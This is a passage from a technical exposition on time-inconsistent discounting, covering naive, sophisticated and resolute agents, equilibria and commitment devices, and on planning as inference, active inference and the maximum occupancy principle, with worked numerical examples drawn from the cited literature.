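| 1, 1, 3 | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

At the first step, the agent prefers the rewards 1, 1, 3, which it values at 9. At the second step, however, it will take a reward of 3 immediately, because it then values that at 9 and continuing at 6. (A misprint in the paper puts the first step's weights on one side of this comparison, which would make it 9 against 9.) Judged from the first step, continuing therefore leads to a value of 5, while taking the 4 immediately is worth 8. A sophisticated agent foresees its later choice and takes the 4. A naive agent continues and ends up with 5, while a resolute agent keeps to its original plan and gets 9.

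The sophisticated agent's choice can depend on an option that it never takes. If finishing at the second step paid only 1 instead of 3, an agent that continued past the first step would then wait for the third, since 6 is more than 3. Continuing would be worth 9 at the first step, so the agent would continue. It switches from 4, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 3 because of a change to the second-step option, which it takes in neither case. A single list of weights could produce both choices only if it valued the two sequences equally. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of problems to prove that a sophisticated agent doesn't always behave like an agent that maximises some discounted sum.

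Foresight also leads the agent with the growing reward to claim it, but two different policies are possible. The agent waits if it expects to claim the reward at the next step. Otherwise, the reward would come too late to have any weight, so it claims the reward now. Its policy must therefore alternate between claiming and waiting. In one equilibrium, it claims at every odd step and gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, it claims at every even step and gets 2/3 at step 2. Both policies satisfy the definition, but the agent prefers the second at step 1, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it could choose that equilibrium because it moves first.

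A deadline would remove the ambiguity. If step 1,000 is the last chance, the agent would claim then. Working backward from there, it would wait at step 999, claim at step 998, and so on, back to waiting at step 1. If the last chance is step 1,001, the same reasoning makes it claim at step 1. Moving a distant deadline by one step therefore changes what the agent does now, even though the agent gives no weight to anything beyond the next step.

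### Existence, ties and multiple equilibria

Pollak showed in 1968 how to find a sophisticated plan by optimising backwards from the end. For problems with a fixed maximum length and finitely many states and actions, this always yields a policy that doesn't randomise. Lattimore and Hutter extend the existence result to problems without an end, if there are finitely many actions and observations and distant rewards matter less and less. They cut the problem off at later and later deadlines, find an equilibrium for each, and pick a sequence of deadlines along which these equilibria converge. They have to pick the sequence because the equilibria may keep switching as the deadline gets later, as in the growing reward example.

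In an equilibrium, choices may have to depend on more than the current state. Ekeland and Lazrak report that Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari constructed a simple game of finite length that has no equilibrium in which choices are non-random and depend only on the current state. Steven Goldman later showed that equilibria exist in such games if choices may depend on the past. Backward induction rules this problem out when there are finitely many states and actions and the game must end by a fixed step.

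Skalse and Abate describe a game with no fixed length in which an agent can repeatedly take a small reward, with a 1% chance each time that the game ends, or set off on a long path to a large one. If the agent expects always to take the small reward later, it does better to set off now, but if it expects to set off at the next chance, it does better to take the small reward once more first. They conclude that a sophisticated agent must randomise here, but their proof covers only policies that act the same way on every visit. An agent can be sophisticated without randomising if it counts its visits and takes the small reward many times before each point at which it would set off.

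Sophisticated policies need not be unique even in very short problems, because ties can matter to an earlier self. Take an agent with weights 1/(1 + t) that can have 1/2 now or move on. If it moves on, it can have 1 at the next step or 2 at the step after. When it gets there, these are worth 1 and 2/2, so it doesn't mind which it takes. At the start, however, they are worth 1/2 and 2/3. Skalse and Abate point out that two policies are sophisticated here:

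- move on and then wait for the 2, which is worth 2/3 at the start;
- take the 1/2 at once, and take the 1 if the second choice ever arises.

Averaging the two sophisticated policies gives one that isn't sophisticated, so the set of sophisticated policies is not convex. An agent that tosses a coin at the second choice values moving on at 7/12, so it should never take the option worth 1/2, but the averaged policy takes it half the time. To get a unique answer, Skalse and Abate require the agent to choose between tied actions with equal probability.

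*Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (Huang and Zhou, 2018) describes the equilibrium of a finite problem in discrete steps as unique, but this is true only if there are no ties between options or the agent has a rule for breaking them. A problem with no final step may have many equilibria even without ties. In Ekeland and Lazrak's model of successive governments, for example, the economy's capital can settle at any level within an interval, depending on what each government expects its successors to do.

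Strotz proposed that an agent facing this problem should "find the best plan among those he will actually follow". But different selves may disagree about which equilibrium is best. With the growing reward, the self at step 1 prefers claiming at even steps. If the reward were still unclaimed at step 2, the self at that step would prefer claiming at odd steps, which would yield 3/4 instead of 2/3.

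Huang and Zhou show that this disagreement disappears in a class of problems where an agent chooses when to stop and collect a payoff. Their main condition is that d(s)·d(t) ≤ d(s + t) for all delays s and t. Hyperbolic weights and mixtures of exponentials both satisfy it. If a later self prefers to keep waiting, an earlier self, who sees the same wait from further away, prefers it at least as strongly. So if the agent stops under one equilibrium only in situations where it would also stop under another, the first equilibrium is at least as good for every self. Under further technical conditions, one equilibrium is best for every self. The constant horizon violates the inequality, because d(1)·d(1) = 1 while d(2) = 0.

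Under the same condition, Huang and Nguyen-Huu describe how a naive agent could reason its way to an equilibrium. The agent asks what would be best now if its later selves followed its current policy, adopts the answer as its new policy, and repeats. This process converges in suitable problems, but it never does with the growing reward and the constant horizon, because always claiming is the best response to always waiting, and vice versa.

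### When time is continuous

In continuous time there is no next self, because there is another moment between any two. Ekeland and Lazrak let the agent control its behaviour for a short interval and then shrink the interval to zero. Some problems have no equilibrium under this kind of definition.

Tan, Wei and Zhou (2019), in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules*, study an agent that bears a randomly fluctuating cost until it pays a fixed sum K to end it. Suppose K is 100, the cost has a volatility of 20% a year, and the agent's discount function is an equal mixture of two exponentials with rates of 5% and 50% a year. The discount function initially falls at the average of these rates, 27.5% a year, so briefly delaying the payment reduces its present value at a rate of 27.5 a year. The agent therefore won't pay while the running cost is below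 27.5 a year.

Tan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the level at which an agent can plan to stop, which is about 23.8 with these numbers. If the agent planned to wait for a higher level, then just below that level it would expect waiting to cost more than 100, so it would stop at once. No stopping level is both above 27.5 and below 23.8, a conflict that an exponential discounter never faces. The proof also rules out more complicated rules. If the second rate is 30% instead of 50%, the limits are 17.5 and about 19.0, and an equilibrium exists.

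This result depends on how one defines equilibrium. Huang and Nguyen-Huu compare stopping now with continuing until the agent would next stop under the policy. If all later selves would stop immediately, continuing makes no difference, so stopping everywhere always counts as an equilibrium. Tan and colleagues instead compare the gain from a very short delay with the length of the delay, and by that standard the agent may still want to wait. They also consider only policies that don't randomise.

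### Whether foresight helps

Sometimes foresight makes no difference. Ekeland and Lazrak credit David Laibson with finding equilibria in which a person with non-exponential discounting always consumes a fixed share of her wealth. Take a saver with quasi-hyperbolic weights, an endless life, a fixed rate of return and utility equal to the logarithm of consumption. Whether she is naive or sophisticated, the best share to consume now works out as

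(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ)

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, she consumes 13.7% of her wealth in every period, as would an exponential discounter with γ = 0.863. Only a resolute saver differs, because she keeps to her original plan and consumes 13.7% in the first period and 10% in each later one.

In other problems, foresight can help a great deal or do serious harm. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) considers a person who must do something exactly once. If the costs are immediate, naive people *procrastinate*, waiting when a time-consistent person with the same δ would act. If the rewards are immediate, they *preproperate*, acting when such a person would wait. Sophistication reduces procrastination but makes preproperation worse.

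The lecture notes *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) illustrate procrastination with a term paper that becomes more costly to write as the deadline approaches, using four periods and β = 1/2. Suppose δ = 1, the costs are 3, 5, 8 and 13, and the later benefit doesn't depend on when the student writes the paper. For comparison, suppose someone can see one film at the cinema in four weeks, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13.

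| Person | Writes the paper | Sees a film |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent (β = 1) | Period 1, cost 3 | Week 4, worth 13 |
| Naive | Period 4, cost 13 | Week 3, worth 8 |
| Sophisticated | Period 2, cost 5 | Week 1, worth 3 |

The naive student waits until the deadline because, in each earlier period, half of the next period's cost is less than the present cost. The sophisticated student knows in period 2 that if she waits, she will wait again in period 3 and then face a cost of 13. Half of 13 is more than the period 2 cost of 5, so she writes the paper in period 2.

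At the cinema, the same reasoning leaves her worse off. In week 3 she would take the 8, because half of 13 is only 6.5. So in week 2 she expects 8 if she waits, and takes the 5. In week 1 she expects 5 if she waits, and takes the 3. The naive person wrongly believes that she will wait for the best film, so she waits until week 3.

Even a small present bias can do severe harm, according to the working-paper version of O'Donoghue and Rabin (1997), but only to naive people when costs are immediate and only to sophisticated people when rewards are. Suppose that β is 0.9 and that the cost or reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% a period for 50 periods. Waiting one period multiplies its perceived size by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. With a cost, the naive person waits until the end and incurs a cost of 107, while the sophisticated one acts in the second period and incurs 1.1. With a reward, the naive person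 takes it one period before the end and gets 97, while the sophisticated one takes 1 at the start.

### Paying to remove an option

A sophisticated agent that foresees a change in its preferences has a reason to give up some reward for *commitment*, which means restricting its later choices or attaching penalties to some of them. With the weights [2, 1, 2] and [*, 3, 1], committing in advance to its choice at the second step would raise the agent's value from 8 to 9. Since immediate reward has weight 2, the agent would give up to half a unit of reward now to make that commitment.

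Suppose the gym fines members 1.5 if they go home without exercising. After buying a membership, the agent compares −1.5 for going home with −1 for exercising, so it exercises. The sophisticated agent foresees this and buys the membership, which gives it a value of 1 instead of 0. It never pays the fine because it always exercises.

A fine of 0.5 is too small to change what a member does. The sophisticated agent stays at home, but the naive one buys the membership because it believes it will exercise, goes home, and ends up with −1 − 0.5/2 = −1.25. Weak commitments can therefore hurt the agents that most need help. A naive agent also sees no reason to pay for a strong commitment, since it already expects to carry out its plan. This could explain why so few subjects in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues would give up even 25 cents for commitment, but a bias too small to do them much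 harm could also explain it.

Commitment also reduces flexibility. Suppose there is a chance q that the member gets injured before the second step and has to pay the fine of 1.5. An injured member's payoff is −1 − 1.5/2 = −1.75, so buying is worthwhile only if (1 − q) − 1.75q is positive, which requires q to be below about 36%. A contract that excuses injured members avoids the loss if the gym can check who is injured. If it can't, uninjured members can claim an injury to escape the commitment.

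### The case for resoluteness

A resolute agent gets the benefits of commitment without giving anything up to bind itself. Judged by its initial weights, it never does worse than a naive or sophisticated agent with the same options.

One objection is that the agent no longer has its original weights. After buying the membership, it values exercising at −1 and going home at 0, and its earlier preference for exercising doesn't change these values. If it exercises anyway, it seems either to be acting against its preferences or to have had dated preferences all along.

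The growing reward suggests a reply. A resolute agent with a horizon of 2 claims 2/3 at step 2, though by then it would rather have 3/4 at step 3. But if it waited for that reason, it would have the same reason to wait at step 3, and it would end up with nothing. Keeping to the plan gives it 2/3 instead of 0, which is better by the weights of both step 1 and step 2, and leaves no later self worse off. In this case the agent can justify resoluteness even by its current preferences, as long as the realistic alternative is to go on replanning.

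This reply fails in the gym example, because the self that has to exercise does get the outcome it prefers by going home. The resolute agent can only say that its earlier self wanted it to exercise, and that its self one step later will be glad of the 30. Whether these reasons are good enough depends on whether an agent should give any weight to preferences it doesn't have when it chooses, which the discount function can't determine.

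Resoluteness also makes an agent's choice depend on when it started planning. Two agents in the same state, with the same discount function and options, may choose differently because one began two steps earlier. A defender can answer that people often treat having made a plan as a reason to carry it out, and that a resolute policy still responds to news because it specifies an action for every history. But it can do this only for events the agent thought of when it made the plan. If something else happens, the agent has to plan again and decide whether to discount from the original date or from the present. If it discounts from the present after each surprise, it will behave more like a naive agent the more often it is surprised.

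A sophisticated agent has to know exactly what its discount weights will be at every later step, and even then it may face several equilibria with no basis for choosing between them. Lattimore and Hutter consider it unclear whether an agent should always play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They take the lack of a unique equilibrium as another reason to use time-consistent discounting, but only someone who can choose the agent's weights can do this.

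## How planning as inference represents motivation

The agents so far have given every plan a value and chosen the plan with the highest value. In planning as inference, the agent instead assumes that things have gone well and infers which actions probably led there, much as a doctor infers a cause from a symptom. This calculation uses a probability to represent how much the agent wants an outcome.

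### Building the model

The planner starts with two sets of beliefs: a prior over action sequences, p(a), and a model of their effects, p(s | a). The prior does not depend on rewards, and may be uniform or favour habitual actions. The model gives the probability that action sequence a leads to state sequence s.

The planner then adds an artificial event for each step, the *optimality variable* Oₜ, which is 1 if the step "went well" and 0 otherwise. Its probability rises with reward:

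p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp((rₜ − c)/λ)

Here c is the largest possible reward, and λ is the *temperature* (no longer the hazard rate, which is also commonly written λ). Subtracting c keeps the probability from exceeding 1. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) uses this form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that exp(r/λ) can also be treated as just a weight instead of a probability, which makes c unnecessary.

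The planner conditions on Oₜ being 1 at every step, although nobody observes Oₜ. The probability that every step goes well is the product of the separate probabilities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this product is proportional to exp(R/λ), where R is the total reward. Planning as inference uses an exponential because it turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities.

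If each action sequence has one known result, with total reward R(a), Bayes' rule gives

p(a | every step goes well) ∝ p(a) · exp(R(a)/λ).

### Three paths

Suppose an agent can take one of three paths, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and initially considers them equally probable.

| Reward | Prior | Probability of going well, λ = 1 | Posterior, λ = 1 | Posterior, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
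| 1 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At λ = 1, each extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.7) times as probable, and at λ = 0.5, about 7.4 times. As λ approaches zero, the agent becomes certain to take the best path, and as λ grows without limit, its choices approach the prior.

In this model, the reward determines which states the agent is motivated to reach, and the temperature λ determines how strongly. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) describe 1/λ as scoring "how motivated the agent is" to reach the states with the most reward. This distinction only makes sense on a fixed scale of reward, because choices depend only on the ratio r/λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

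The agent's choices also depend on its prior. Suppose the path worth 0 is staying in bed, and the agent's habits give the three paths, from best to worst, prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At λ = 1, the agent takes the best path 34% of the time and stays in bed 28% of the time. At λ = 0.5, it does so 66% and 7% of the time, respectively. A more motivated agent is therefore one whose choices are influenced more by rewards relative to habits.

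The posterior is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all the probability distributions q over action sequences, it maximises

(expected reward under q) − λ · KL(q, p)

where the *KL divergence* is the average of ln(q/p) under q. It is zero if q and the prior p are the same, and it grows as they move apart. The temperature is thus the price, in reward, of departing from the prior. With the uniform prior and λ = 1, the posterior has an expected reward of 1.575 and pays 0.266, which leaves 1.309. Always taking the best path leaves only 2 − 1.099 = 0.901, and keeping to the prior leaves 1.

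"Strength" here means how reliably the agent picks the better option. The everyday sense of motivation also includes working harder or moving faster. To represent that, a modeller has to include working hard among the actions and give it a penalty.

### The soft Bellman equation

Listing every action sequence soon becomes impractical, but the planner can work backwards, as with the Bellman recursion. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, so that taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′. Let B(s) be the average of exp(remaining reward/λ) over all the ways of acting from s, weighted by the prior. At the end nothing remains, so B = 1. Before that,

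B(s) = Σ p(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/λ) · B(s′)

where the sum runs over the actions. Now define V(s) = λ ln B(s), which means that B(s) = exp(V(s)/λ). Substituting this gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

V(s) = λ ln Σ p(a | s) · exp((r(s, a) + V(s′))/λ)

The posterior probability of an action in state s is its term in the sum, divided by the whole sum:

π(a | s) = p(a | s) · exp((r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s))/λ)

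As the temperature λ approaches zero, the largest term dominates the sum, and V(s) becomes the maximum of r + V(s′), which is the ordinary Bellman recursion without discounting. At higher temperatures, V(s) lies between this maximum and the average of r + V(s′) under the prior.

To illustrate the recursion, suppose the best of the three paths branches off first, with prior probability 1/3, and the other two separate at a later fork. At λ = 1 the value of the later fork is ln(½e¹ + ½e⁰) = 0.62. The two terms at the start are then ⅓e² = 2.46 and ⅔e^0.62 = 1.24, so the agent takes the best path with probability 2.46/3.70 = 0.665, as before. A prior that is uniform over the actions at each fork, instead of over paths, gives a different result. The best path then has prior probability 1/2, and the agent takes it with probability 0.80.

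The planner applies discounting by multiplying each reward by its weight d(t), which causes the same inconsistencies as before. For example, the agent with weights 1/(1 + t) chooses between a reward of 10 at time 10 and a reward of 15 at time 12. At the start, with a uniform prior and λ = 1, it favours waiting, with a probability of 0.56. By time 10, that probability has dropped below 0.01 if its discounting slides, but it remains 0.56 under dated discounting.

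Exponential discounting affects this agent differently from one that always takes the best plan, because rescaling all the weights now acts like changing the temperature. With sliding exponential weights and γ = 0.9, the probability of waiting for the reward of 15 rises from 0.68 at the start to 0.90 at time 10. The agent never reverses its ranking, but it becomes more likely to choose the plan it ranks higher as the rewards get closer.

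These calculations all assume deterministic dynamics. When chance affects the next state, conditioning on success also distorts the planner's beliefs about chance.

### How the method developed

Hagai Attias proposed planning by probabilistic inference in 2003. His method looked for the single most probable course of action. In 2006 Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey made the policy part of the model and adjusted it to maximize the probability of success. Control theorists arrived at similar mathematics from a different starting point. Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2006 studied problems in which exponentiating the value function makes the Bellman equation linear, like the equation for B(s), and so much easier to solve. Matthew Botvinick and Toussaint presented planning as inference to psychologists in a 2012 review.

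Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, connected this work to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives programs a bonus for varying their actions. He showed that the two match exactly under deterministic dynamics. Under uncertain dynamics, the match requires *variational inference*, which chooses the best approximation from a restricted family of distributions. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the framework is the basis of soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm.

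### Which kind of inference?

Researchers have used the term "planning as inference" for several calculations. The differences between them show up when an agent can react to what it observes as it acts.

Suppose a traveller's only goal is to reach the other side. She can take a ferry, which gets through by one of three channels, each with probability 0.2, and otherwise turns back. Or she can walk to a pair of bridges. Exactly one bridge will be open, with equal probability for each, and she will see which when she arrives.

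| Type of inference | What it compares | Ferry | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Chance of success if the prior decides all later actions | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Most probable (MAP) | Probability of the likeliest single successful course of events | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Marginal MAP | Chance of success of the best fixed action sequence | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Planning | Chance of success of the best policy | 0.6 | 1 |

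The traveller should walk to the bridges, because she is then certain to get across. Marginal inference with a uniform prior favours the ferry, since it assumes that she will pick a bridge at random. Marginal MAP inference also favours the ferry, because it requires her to choose a bridge before setting out. MAP inference picks the bridges, but only by luck, as it would pick the ferry if the ferry had a single channel that was open 60% of the time.

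Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, put all four on a common footing. Each type of inference looks for a distribution q over states and actions that maximises an average log-probability, with rewards included, plus an *entropy* term. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when the outcome is certain and ln n when n outcomes are equally probable. The types differ only in which entropy they count:

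- marginal inference counts the entropy of both states and actions;
- MAP inference counts none;
- marginal MAP inference subtracts the entropy of the whole action sequence, as it looks before the agent starts;
- planning subtracts only the uncertainty about each action that remains once the agent knows its state.

If an agent reacts to its surroundings, its actions are uncertain in advance but settled once it sees what state it is in. Marginal MAP inference penalises that uncertainty and so leads to rigid plans, while the planning weights don't penalise it. When the dynamics are deterministic, the agent has nothing unexpected to react to, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference then agree.

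They also tested the difference on 5,000 small random problems. Their approximate version of planning inference did best when outcomes were highly random. Exact MAP and marginal MAP inference did better when there was little randomness, because the approximation then did more harm than using the wrong type of inference. On six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition, their method clearly outperformed the strongest earlier method mainly on the two sets with substantial randomness. On a problem they designed to require reactions, their method earned a reward of 1 and the earlier method earned 0.33.

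The type of inference also affects what the temperature λ represents. The probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for the three paths come from marginal inference, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions spread out. Under planning inference, the agent always takes the best path, whatever the temperature, and λ sets how willing the agent is to take risks. λ can be interpreted as the strength of motivation only under marginal inference.

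*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead computes a posterior over whole policies, each of which fixes one action for every state. Its planner acts by sampling from that posterior, so its behaviour is still random, but each policy can respond to chance outcomes.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory of brain and behaviour, associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which perception and action both serve to reduce *variational free energy*, an upper bound on how surprising an agent's observations are under its model of the world. Instead of a reward function, the agent has a *preference prior*, a probability distribution that gives higher probability to the outcomes it wants. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes this prior as proportional to exponentiated reward. At λ = 1, it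 gives the three paths probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Planning as inference treats wanting as a kind of expectation, but the agent still keeps its preferences separate from its predictions. A hungry agent can give "being fed" a high probability in its preference prior while its model of the world predicts, correctly, that the cupboard is empty. It then looks for a plan that brings the predicted outcomes closer to the preferred ones.

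The agent scores each plan by its *expected free energy*, and lower is better:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

- *Risk* is the KL divergence between the outcomes that the agent predicts under the plan and the ones it prefers.
- *Ambiguity* is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the true state.
- *Novelty* is how much it expects to learn about the workings of its environment.

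The risk term makes the agent pursue goals, and the other two make it seek information. If a mouse is at the junction of a T-shaped maze, with food in one arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm, these terms can lead it to visit the cue first. A reward maximiser that plans over policies would also go there first, if the cue raises its expected reward by more than the detour lowers it. Active inference adds a value for information apart from any reward it leads to.

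Even minimising the risk term alone differs from maximising reward. If each of the three paths leads to a certain outcome, their risks at λ = 1 are 0.408, 1.408 and 2.408, and choosing in proportion to exp(−G) gives the familiar probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A lottery that pays 2, 1 or 0 with these probabilities matches the preference prior exactly, so its risk is zero. The agent prefers it to the path that always pays 2, although the lottery's average reward is only 1.575. At λ = 0.5 the order reverses, because the lottery's risk is 0.160 and the risk of always getting 2 is 0.143.

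Da Costa and colleagues show that, among fixed action sequences, those with the lowest expected free energy maximise expected reward as λ approaches zero. But the standard method chooses optimally only when the agent plans a single step ahead. For longer plans, it gives weight to later actions that the agent would never take. A recursive version called sophisticated inference assumes that the agent will also choose well later. In the same limit, it coincides with backward induction and so finds the best policy over any finite number of steps. Like the sophisticated agents of the previous section, this agent plans around its own later choices, but its preferences stay the same.

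Until recently, programmers mostly minimised expected free energy with purpose-built search procedures, although the theory treats everything as inference. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries therefore add *epistemic priors*, which favour plans and states that bring information, to the agent's model. Minimising ordinary variational free energy in the enlarged model then minimises expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. However, the epistemic priors depend on the posterior that they help to determine, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed before inference begins.

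Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, replace these circular priors with explicit entropy terms. They also find that an agent with only the epistemic terms still performs a form of marginal inference, which can assume that lucky events will happen, so it also needs the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. In three grid worlds, agents with both corrections did better than agents that lacked either. The resulting method is variational inference, like the other types in the table above, and its particular choice of entropy terms makes it active inference.

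None of this explains where a preference prior comes from. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, gave four agents different preference distributions for the same navigation task. Some had intermediate goals and others had only the final one. The agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their environment worked. Choosing a preference prior thus raises much the same design problem as choosing a reward function.

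### Hunger, diets and birthdays

In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) turn this mathematics into a psychological theory of how people combine knowing how to get things with wanting them. They consider a diner deciding whether to have dessert. The control side of the problem concerns what her actions will bring about. At home she can help herself, but in a restaurant she has to ask a waiter, unless it is buffet day. The motivational side concerns what is worth having. Hunger makes cake attractive, but she prefers an apple when she remembers her diet, and cake again when she remembers that it is her birthday.

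Pezzulo and colleagues arrange both the control hierarchy and the motivational hierarchy in levels, from immediate impulses and bodily signals, through general rules such as the diet, to particular occasions such as the birthday. Higher levels of the control hierarchy pass goals down to lower ones as preference priors. The motivational hierarchy sets the *precision* of each goal, or how much weight it gets. Precision has the same role as 1/λ. A goal with low precision barely affects behaviour, and as its precision rises, the agent more strongly favours actions that serve it.

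Planning as inference represents bodily needs as prediction errors. For example, the brain predicts a certain level of blood sugar, and a shortfall is an error that the person can remove by eating. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* distinguishes this internal error, which signals the need, from an external error, which specifies what the animal has to bring about in the world to meet that need. In the 2018 theory, hunger then energises action by raising the precision of food-related goals.

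If each goal has its own precision, changing one goal's precision can reverse which option is more likely, which changing a single temperature cannot do. Suppose hunger favours cake over an apple by 2 units of log-probability, and the diet favours the apple by 2. If the precisions are 1 for hunger and 0.5 for the diet, the net support for cake is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the diner chooses cake with a probability of 0.73. Doubling both precisions raises this to 0.88, just as halving a single temperature would. But if only the diet's precision rises, to 1.5, the net support becomes −1 and the probability falls to 0.27.

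With several goals, a change in strength can also change the direction of behaviour, which is another way a plan can fail. The diner may resolve at lunch to skip dessert and order it at dinner because she has become hungrier, even if she discounts the future exponentially. If she had foreseen her hunger, she could have treated it as part of the state and planned for it, and her change of mind would then not be due to time inconsistency.

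The theory maps the control hierarchy to the outer (dorsolateral) parts of the frontal lobes and related circuits, and the motivational hierarchy to inner, lower (ventromedial) regions. Neuroscientists broadly accept this division. The claim that the motivational regions work by setting the precision of goals is more specific and has less support. In the article's simulated game, a player can accept a low offer or wait for a higher one, at the risk of losing both. The simulated player waits, and its confidence in its plan changes with whether the high offer arrives. This shows that active inference can produce patience and self-restraint. But the game has no hierarchy of goals, as Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not test the new part of the theory.

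### Motivation without reward

Some researchers go further and argue that reward is the wrong starting point. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) discuss an experiment in which neurons in a dish appeared to learn the video game Pong. Whenever the culture missed the ball, the experimenters stimulated it with unpredictable noise. Friston and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't explain the result because nobody knows what such a culture finds rewarding, whereas their theory implies that the culture should avoid surprise.

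But a preference for predictable input can be rewritten as a reward. If p is the preferred probability of an outcome, the reward function λ ln p produces the same preference prior. The experiment may be evidence against the idea that learning requires an external reward signal, but it can't rule out describing that learning in terms of reward. The information terms in expected free energy are harder to rewrite as rewards, because they depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on the state of the world.

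Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a theory with neither rewards nor preferred outcomes. According to their *maximum occupancy principle*, agents act so as to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. Food matters only because an agent without energy can no longer do anything. In the simplest version, which counts only the variety of actions, the value of a state is

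V(s) = ln Σ exp(γ · E[V(s′)])

where the sum runs over the available actions and γ is an exponential discount factor. This looks like the soft Bellman equation with every reward set to zero, but one difference is crucial. The soft Bellman equation averages over actions, so without rewards every state has a value of 0 and the agent just follows its prior. Here the terms are added up, and each extra option increases the value. With γ = 0.9, a state that offers two actions forever is worth ln 2/(1 − 0.9), about 6.9, and one that offers nine is worth about 22. Death, where the only "action" is to stay put, is worth 0.

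Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated such an agent in a world of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy. When the agent had plenty of energy, it wandered through all four rooms, and when it was running low, it headed almost straight for food. A second agent maximised food but acted at random just often enough to survive as long as the first. It spent most of its time beside a single food source. A third agent, which only moved at random, soon died.

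The first agent therefore showed something that looks like hunger, although its objective has no term for food. This behavior came from the design of its world, in which running out of energy ends all further choice. This dependence on the environment is also the theory's main limitation as an account of wanting. If pizza and pasta would leave a person with the same energy and the same future options, the principle gives her no reason to prefer either, so her preference for pizza needs another explanation.

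*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared the two theories in a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. The agents had to visit a source to find out whether it had food. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy. At a low temperature it settled beside one source and lived long, while at a higher temperature it explored more and died sooner. At the setting where the two agents lived about equally long and acted about equally randomly, the maximum occupancy agent moved between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

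Moreno-Bote helped originate maximum occupancy, and the grid suits that theory. All the useful information was at the food sources, which gave the active inference agent a reason to stay near one of them. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the agent to explore more in richer environments. Alex Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats the two theories as closely related. Both favour varied futures, but the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit in active inference's preferences and implicit in the way maximum occupancy treats death.

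Although Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that maximum occupancy has no parameter to tune, its discount factor, γ, can change what the agent seeks, even in the simplest version, which has no temperature. In another simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent moved at random in one room, whatever action it chose. An agent that also valued varied states was drawn to this room at some values of γ and avoided it at others.

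## Discounting as a belief about when rewards stop

Planning as inference treats reward as a probability, and it can treat discounting as one too. The planner gives every reward its full value, however late it comes, but doesn't know when rewards will stop. Its *horizon prior*, a probability distribution over that stopping time, determines the discount weights.

### From a horizon prior to discount weights

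Suppose rewards arrive at every step up to a random last step T, which the agent's actions don't affect. The agent gets the reward at step t only if T is t or later, so that reward adds P(T ≥ t)·E[rₜ] to the expected total. The discount weight is therefore the survival function:

d(t) = P(T ≥ t) = S(t)

Linzner and Koeppl (2019), in *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes*, derive this in continuous time for a planner that conditions on things going well at every moment until T. The expected total is the reward accumulated up to T, averaged over the possible values of T. Changing the order of integration shows that this weights each moment's reward by the probability that T comes later. Exponential discounting requires the prior over T to have density −ln(γ)·γ^T. (The article omits the minus sign, making the density negative, but its discount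 weight, γ^t, is correct.) Other priors give other discount functions, but generally without a Bellman equation.

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, instead use a mixture of problems of every possible length, each of which pays a single reward at its last step. A reward at step t counts only if the problem ends then, so its weight is P(T = t). The reward is either 0 or 1, and the probability of getting a 1 represents the size of an ordinary reward. With the prior P(T) = (1 − γ)γ^T, the overall probability of getting a 1 is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward, so the policy that maximizes this probability is also the one with the highest value. This version needs neither exponentiated rewards nor a temperature.

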